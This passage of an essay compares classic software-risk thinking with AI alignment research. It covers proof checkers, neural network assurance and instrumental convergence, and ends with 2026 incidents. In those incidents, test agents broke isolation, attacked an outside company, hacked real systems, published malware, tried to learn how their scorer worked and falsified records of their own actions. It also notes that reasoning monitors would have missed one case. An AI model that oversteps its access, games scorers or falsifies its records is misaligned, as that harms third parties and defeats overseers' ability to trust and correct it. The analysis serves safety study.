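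OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 showed that the gap matters in practice. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

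Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind the statement run to about 5,600 lines. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions. This is the mathematical version of Leveson's point that a proof cannot show that the requirements are wrong.

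### Checking the checker

Neumann's proviso about the checker also mattered. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written by a different programmer in another language.

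Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The checkers' combined error rate, however low, does not apply when a person or an AI is searching for the one bad proof that gets past both. For example, if two checkers each miss one bad proof in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss only one in 100 million, but only when nobody is searching for it.

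In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the logician Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some. A researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught every bug the AI found. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than ordinary mathematical work, but they show that a second checker can help.

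Lean's developers responded as Neumann would have recommended, by proving properties of the checker. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced con-leche, a checker with a proof that it is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Breitner recalled in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that when the Riemann proof appeared in November, people rushing to check it used con-leche.

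Some assumptions always remain. The consistency proof for con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still make it accept a false theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Both versions still depend on the processor, where Neumann wanted the proofs to begin.

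### Claims that events have overtaken

Several of Parnas's technical claims were wrong or soon became so. He wrote that character recognition "has not been solved", and that websites could therefore keep programs out by asking visitors to read distorted letters. This was already out of date in 2017, since Google had reported in 2014 that its software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Current AI models routinely read photographed pages and handwriting. His advice to avoid character recognition where a machine-readable copy of the text exists is still sensible.

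Parnas also wrote that artificial neural networks can perform "simple tasks", that conventional programs are generally more efficient, and that there was no reason to think an artificial brain would be a practical way to solve problems. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a general-purpose model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis came a little over a year later. No conventional program had done anything comparable. Parnas's claim about efficiency still holds for tasks with a good known algorithm, such as sorting a list, but he made it about neural networks in general.

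Neumann overstated the limits of trained neural networks when he wrote in his column that one "can do no better than the data it is fed". A network that proves a theorem nobody had proved before has done better than its data in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

Neither man seems to have expected AI to help with verification. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. The labour of writing proofs was one of the main obstacles to Neumann's layered scheme, and AI may remove much of that labour. People would then rely on conventional code with a proof, and would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

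### Why inner workings still matter

Parnas's demand to know how a device works has held up better than his predictions. Bloomfield and his coauthor Rushby, who works in the SRI laboratory where Neumann spent most of his career, support it with numbers in the June 2025 revision of their paper. They start with the obvious alternative, testing the device until everyone is satisfied.

If the only thing known about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. A system with rate λ survives *n* hours with probability e^(−λn). Integrating over λ gives 1/*n* for surviving the first *n* hours and 1/(2*n*) for surviving 2*n*, and their ratio is one half.

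Aircraft makers have to keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Knowledge of the design greatly reduces the testing needed. If engineers have examined a system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A maker who needs confidence in only the first 100,000 hours of service can then test for 10,000 hours, which takes six weeks with ten copies, and use each year of safe service as evidence for the next.

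Neural networks do not offer this shortcut. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet predict from the weights what the network will do in every case. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider it infeasible to assure such a component by examining it. Parnas reached the same conclusion but did not tie it to a required failure rate, so he was too strict about systems that can tolerate some failures. If one failure in 1,000 hours is tolerable, careful testing may be enough, even for a device whose workings are poorly understood.

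For more dangerous uses, they propose surrounding the AI with "guards", simpler components that engineers can assure by conventional means. For instance, an AI may fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it leaves. Sometimes a change to the task makes a guard possible. An automated shuttle bus on its own track, for example, does not need to recognise pedestrians. Parnas had told a similar story about a laboratory whose robots could not find tools in a heap. The engineers had workers hand each tool to a robot, which put it in a box and recorded its location.

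Guards work less well when the system has to recognise what is around it. A guard that stops a car from hitting people has to locate them, which usually takes another neural network. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never worked out her path. Unlike a proof checker, which has the whole proof as input, a guard on the road has only sensor data, so Neumann's independent check is hardest to build for some of the systems that most need it.

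The remaining option is to make the networks themselves intelligible, which is the aim of interpretability research. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that researchers had linked some learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but judged this "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". They also cited later work that found significant differences between the concepts language models form and those people use. Even a complete list of a network's concepts would not show how the network combines them on an untried input, so it would not answer the question Floyd asked about the parser, which was what inputs it could handle.

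## How this view of risk differs from that of AI alignment research

Parnas worried about programs that give wrong answers in cases nobody can predict. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, share his unease about programs nobody can inspect. But they mainly fear a program that is very effective at pursuing a goal nobody chose.

Concerns about AI alignment are older than "Inside Risks". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that "the purpose put into the machine" might not match what people want. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine able to improve itself could escape control. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes both warnings in its historical sketch.

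### How a system acquires the wrong goal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes two ways it can arise. In *goal misspecification*, developers give the system an objective that differs from what they want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system follows the right objective in training but applies it in unintended ways in other situations.

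If a city trains a program to run a school crossing and rewards it for a low number of recorded collisions there, the program might never show the walk signal, so that children give up and cross further down the road, where nobody counts the accidents. Leveson would call that a wrong requirement. If the city rewards the right thing but every pupil wears a yellow cap during training, the program might learn to stop cars for yellow caps and then ignore a bareheaded child in the school holidays. This second failure has no close counterpart in conventional software, because the requirement was correct and nobody wrote a faulty line of code.

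Neither program could threaten the city as a whole. The larger fear concerns systems that plan. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains this fear through "instrumental convergence", the thesis that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. A planning program at the crossing could keep its collision count low more reliably if the traffic office were unable to change its settings, so locking the office out would serve its goal even though nobody had asked for that.

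Uuk and colleagues focus on this case because recovering from a system that resists correction would be much harder than recovering from one that is merely unpredictable. The harm could therefore be permanent and, if the system were widely used, worldwide. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

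*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) divides AI risks into deliberate misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, in which no single person or system is at fault. According to the paper, standard practices such as testing should drastically reduce mistakes because mistakes involve no adversary. Its strategy therefore focuses on misuse and misalignment, for which it treats ordinary engineering as insufficient. Most of the cases in Neumann's collection would count as mistakes or misuse under this scheme.

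### Five points of comparison

| | "Inside Risks" | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts examine | The total system, from hardware to users and surroundings (Neumann's June 2022 column) | A model's propensities, compared with people's intentions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
| Cause of harm | Parts that interact badly and requirements that are wrong (Leveson's February 2020 column) | A capable system that pursues an unintended goal (*International AI Safety Report*) |
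| Evidence | Public reports of past mishaps (Neumann's *Illustrative Risks*) | Theoretical argument and experiments on models (Uuk and colleagues) |
| Remedy | Sound requirements, proofs and independent checks (Neumann's June 2022 column) | Good oversight of the model, to begin with (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*) |
| Largest harm considered | Deaths, and failures of services that a country depends on (Neumann's *Illustrative Risks*) | Human extinction (Center for AI Safety) |

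The last row makes the two sides look further apart than they were. In the 1980s Parnas publicly left the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles, because he knew it could not meet its advertised goals. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer recalls this in a Communications of the ACM blog post that was not part of the column. So at least one of the column's main writers had thought hard about software whose failure could be catastrophic for a whole country, though he had not been thinking about software that resists correction.

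The mishaps Neumann reported really happened, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Alignment experiments have controlled conditions and a known number of trials, but the conditions are often artificial. Uuk and colleagues tried to measure how much this artificiality matters by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy oneself. Three of the authors separately judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote and classed a study as "speculative" if it clearly failed any of the three criteria.

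The reviewers rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence on self-copying was contradictory. The evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned towards models lacking it. No study scored high on whether its result would hold in the real world. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so even these modest ratings may overstate the evidence. However, they covered only models released up to mid-2025, and they noted that a realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly.

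### What the column's circle said

Parnas said in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that questions of "robot ethics", including whether AIs will treat us ethically, distract from the real question: "Is the machine trustworthy enough to be used?" Introducing a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) said he expected AI techniques to make software-intensive systems "even less trustworthy than they are now". In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he also wrote that he did not share the fear that AI would make humans superfluous.

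Parnas's dismissal does not work against alignment research, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal is not trustworthy enough to use. His complaint about language is harder to answer. He thought human terms such as "learn" hide the actual mechanism, and alignment researchers also use human terms, such as "goals" and "deception". They can meet the objection by defining these terms through measurable behaviour. Parnas praised Alan Turing for doing this when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game that has observable results.

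Neumann himself made few remarks on the subject. In his 2023 notes for Software Engineering Notes, he listed ChatGPT among the systems released without weighing the risks. He was criticizing the company's conduct and did not discuss the model's goals. No statement by him on human extinction or on losing control of AI has been found, though the Forum's large archive may contain one.

In RISKS Forum's *Risks Digest 33.76* (2023), about six weeks after the extinction statement, contributor Lauren Weinstein warned that uncontrolled AI would do "irreparable, destabilizing damage to society". He was writing about film studios that wanted to replace actors and, more broadly, about companies whose AI could wreck millions of lives, although his warning sounds like an alignment researcher's.

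Bruce Schneier, a frequent contributor to the column, signed the extinction statement but qualified his support within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and regretted not paying more attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

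Two years later, Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, came closer to the alignment view than this suggests. His definition of trustworthy AI requires that people understand the AI's values and goals and that it work in the user's interest. But he expected the conflict of interest to come from the company that owns the AI, as when a chatbot recommends a hotel that has paid for the recommendation. Such a model could follow its developer's intentions perfectly and still work against its user's interest. Schneier wanted laws to bind the people who build and control AI because "there is always a human responsible", though he allowed that this might not be true forever.

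Meyer was blunter in his blog post. He dismissed fears of machines taking over as science fiction, and wrote that the most menacing risk in AI was "stuff that does not work". But he also passed on an idea he thought he had seen on the RISKS Forum, though he could not find it again. A learning algorithm might have arrived at Volkswagen's emissions trick without a dishonest engineer, by finding that it scored better if it behaved differently during a test. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, a risk that comes from software succeeding at what it was trained to do.

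Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had tried to address both concerns in 2015, also outside the column, in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM. They asked computer scientists to focus on five near-term risks: bugs, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. They named the risk from instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice and gave the example of a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 mph. They thought many stories of runaway superintelligence were variations on this example, so an ordinary engineering problem and the alignment problem could share a cause. They also wanted research on loss of control, even if researchers judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future".

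### The best objection to each view

A collection of past mishaps cannot include a kind of failure that has not happened yet. Neumann's Forum ran for four decades, but for most of that time no system could plan an escape from control, so the absence of such escapes from its pages is weak reassurance. Schneier answered by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, long before any belligerent ones. If Brooks is right, a record of mishaps will give warning, provided people notice the early cases and have time to act on them. Uuk and colleagues caution that the worst failures may be impossible to detect, attribute or recover from.

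Alignment researchers face the opposite objection, that by focusing on a model's goals they pay less attention to ordinary faults and to the systems around the model. Some accept this. *TASRA* calls the picture of one human facing one machine "not enough", and gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single company was responsible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes closer to Neumann's idea of the total system. It treats the danger as people losing control of existing systems because AI exposes those systems to more variety than they can handle.

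Google DeepMind's researchers had argued that engineers already know how to prevent mistakes, so new research should go where methods are missing. This is a sensible way to divide research money but less convincing as a prediction, because it assumes that AI companies will apply the known methods, and in 2026 some did not.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the results for the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.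 OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all of the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

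Neumann's approach explains how the agents got out. OpenAI's agents could reach each other through an internal service they all used, much as an airliner's entertainment system and flight controls may share a network. At Anthropic, the people running the tests mistakenly believed the environment was isolated, the kind of wrong model that Leveson finds contributes to many accidents. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

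The alignment view explains why the models used the opening. A conventional program with an accidental internet connection does not use it. OpenAI's agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway. At Anthropic, one model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, went to great lengths to publish malicious software in a public repository.

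Anthropic changed its mind about its own cases. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it had decided it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Parnas warns against the same mistake in his column. He describes a German psychologist visiting an AI conference who was amazed that researchers asked chess players how they chose their moves and then believed the answers.

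The company's better evidence came from experiments in which its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue. These experiments are the sort of measurement Parnas wanted, and they support the claim that the fault lay partly in the model.

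The evidence does not support the strongest alignment fears. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in places in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. Even so, the narrow goal of passing a test led hundreds of agents to seek passwords, access and control over records, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Neumann had asked for audit trails that insiders cannot alter, and in this case the software agents were the insiders.

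A rough calculation suggests closing accidental openings in test environments first. In one simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If one test environment in 1,000 had an accidental opening, the older model would do harm in 8 runs out of 10,000 and the newer ones in 3. Closing nine out of ten openings would reduce the older model's figure to 0.8, a larger reduction than the better training achieved.

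But this calculation assumes a fixed number of openings, and capable agents search for them. Safeguards can also fail together. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to the same conclusion as the model, that nothing was real. Containment is therefore the quickest improvement, but it will become less reliable as models improve.

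The incidents fit Brooks's forecast that lesser trouble would come first, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, was less reassured by that. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its root causes, including particular training runs. Mercuri and Neumann had asked for independent inspection of source code in 2016, but in these cases much of what an investigator needs to see is in the training.

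In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity*. The letter states that the incidents can be seen either as evidence for the importance of alignment or as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice, and that the remedy must include both alignment research and stronger containment. Bengio signed it, as did Dietterich, eleven years after his article with Horvitz.

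The signatories asked organisations to immediately start disconnecting models with hacking skills from the internet by default. They also wanted an international body to set standards and keep a record of containment failures. Companies would have to report these failures, which would eventually be made public. Neumann's Forum had relied on volunteers and press reports for such a record. Models whose work requires the internet cannot stay disconnected permanently, so the signatories asked developers to limit what these models are permitted to do according to how well their behaviour can be predicted. They said that nobody yet knows how to balance permissions against predictability, and that the AI and security communities would have to work it out together.
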